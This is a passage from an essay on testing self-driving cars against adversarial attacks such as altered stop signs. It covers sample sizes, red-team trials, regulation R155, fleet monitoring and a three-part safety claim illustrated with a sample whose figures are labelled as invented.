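Testers could instead choose a combination at random for each run, but 59 such runs would put an upper limit only on the average success rate across combinations. If an attack always worked in one of the 36 combinations and never in the others, its average success rate would be 2.8%, and 59 random runs would have a 19% chance of missing it. Testers would do better to search for the worst combinations in simulation and repeat those on a track, along with a few that looked harmless, to check that the simulation ranks them correctly.

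Testers should also drive the same route without an attack, as the lidar team did, so that they don't attribute the detector's ordinary mistakes to the attack. The main result should be what the whole car does, such as whether it runs the stop sign or hits a dummy.

A claim about a class of attackers needs more than repeated runs with one sticker, because another attacker might design a better one. For such a claim, each trial is a whole team trying to fool the car. If three independent teams fail, the formula still allows a 63% chance that the next equally capable team will succeed, and few companies could pay for 59 teams. A company can partly make up for this by giving its testers more help than the attacker in the claim would have, including full access to the software and time to redesign their attack after each failure. If they still fail, an outsider with fewer resources will probably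 fail too, but this is a judgement and has no confidence level. (A certified defence can replace this judgement with a proof, within the limits that the proof assumes.)

### A claim in three parts

The claim should first give the crash rate in ordinary traffic, with the miles, dates, roads, crash severity and human benchmark. Waymo already publishes most of this. It should add that its crash count includes any crashes that attacks caused, but that it doesn't know how many attacks its cars encountered.

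The second part describes an attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, and states how the car performed against attacks within those limits. It also has to list the attacks that the tests left out, because readers may otherwise take a good result against stickers as evidence that the car can withstand lasers.

The third part covers monitoring and response. R155 already requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles on the road continually, to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data, and to report to the authority at least once a year. They must deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't specify how many hours or days that is. If 40 robotaxis each pass an altered sign once a day, they will pass it 14,600 times in a year, so a public claim should state a response time much shorter than a year.

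Monitoring can look for several cars making the same mistake in the same place, without having to identify the attack. Suppose that a car misreads the signs at an average place once in 1,000 passes, and that 40 cars pass each day. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that three or more cars misread the signs there on the same day is about 1 in 100,000. A company that monitored 100,000 places would get about one false alarm a day, which its staff could easily check. In practice there would be more, because a confusing billboard can unintentionally mislead many cars, but the company would want to know about that too.

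Suppose that an attack causes a mistake in half of all passes. The third mistake comes after six passes on average, or about 2.4 hours if the cars drive 16 hours a day. If staff take two hours to check the alarm and reroute the fleet, another five cars pass. With a crash probability of $q = 0.05$ per pass, those 11 passes cause about 0.55 crashes on average. Without any response, there would be two crashes a day.

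Here is a sample claim for a fictional company. All the numbers in it are invented.

> The first part of the claim covers January to June, when the company's cars drove 50 million rider-only miles on surface streets in three cities. They were in 30 injury crashes, or 0.60 per million miles (95% interval 0.40 to 0.86), compared with a human benchmark of 3.0. The count includes any crashes that attacks caused, but the company doesn't know how many attacks the cars met. The second part covers attacks by two trained engineers with three months, $10,000 and no access to the company's software. They can put printed material on or beside the road, but they can't touch the car or aim light or radio signals at it, and the company makes no claim about people who can do either. An independent laboratory tested software release 12, giving its testers full access to the software. On a closed track, in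 dry weather, by day and night, the car ran an altered stop sign in 2 of 300 runs. In another 300 runs, it never hit a dummy pedestrian. With 95% confidence, the tested attacks make the car run the sign in at most 2.1% of passes and hit the pedestrian in at most 1.0%, under the same conditions. The third part covers the company's response to attacks. Staff check every place where three cars make the same unexplained mistake within a day. In 20 unannounced exercises, they recognised 18 simulated attacks and rerouted the fleet within two hours each time. With 95% confidence, they would miss at most 28% of such attacks. The company suspends its service in any city where confirmed attacks exceed 5 per million miles in a week.

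The second part expires with release 12. The limit in the last sentence should be well below the level at which attacks would make the fleet no safer than human drivers, so that the company acts before then.

### Cost, secrecy and unknown attacks

A company that updates its software every few weeks couldn't complete 354 hours of track tests before each release. It could run the full set occasionally and repeat only the five worst combinations in between, which would take 295 runs, or about 49 hours. However, an update may create a weakness in a combination that the shorter test leaves out. R155 similarly requires manufacturers to tell the authority about changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority decides whether the vehicle needs new tests.

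Companies may also object that publishing weaknesses helps attackers. If a claim gives figures for posters but none for lasers, attackers may infer that lasers are worth trying. Under R155, manufacturers share the details only with the authority, and the certificate for a company's security management contains a report number and an expiry date but no test results. That protects the company's secrets, but the public can't tell what the tests covered. A company could publish the class of attacker, the number of runs and the result, and show the successful patterns only to the laboratory and the regulator. Attackers would learn little that isn't already in the research literature.

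A company that keeps its methods secret could choose an attacker so weak that its cars are bound to pass. A regulator or independent laboratory should therefore define the attacker and use the same definition for every company. Even then, developers might train their software on the known test patterns without making it much harder to fool in other ways, so the testers would need to design new patterns for each test.

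The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can test an attack that nobody has thought of. R155 calls for an "exhaustive" risk assessment, but no list of threats is complete, and the second part of the claim covers only the attackers it describes. Monitoring helps because it can detect the car's mistakes, whatever caused them. But it raises an alarm only after several mistakes, so it would miss a new attack used once, on one car. For such attacks, the company can only state that it has no estimate.
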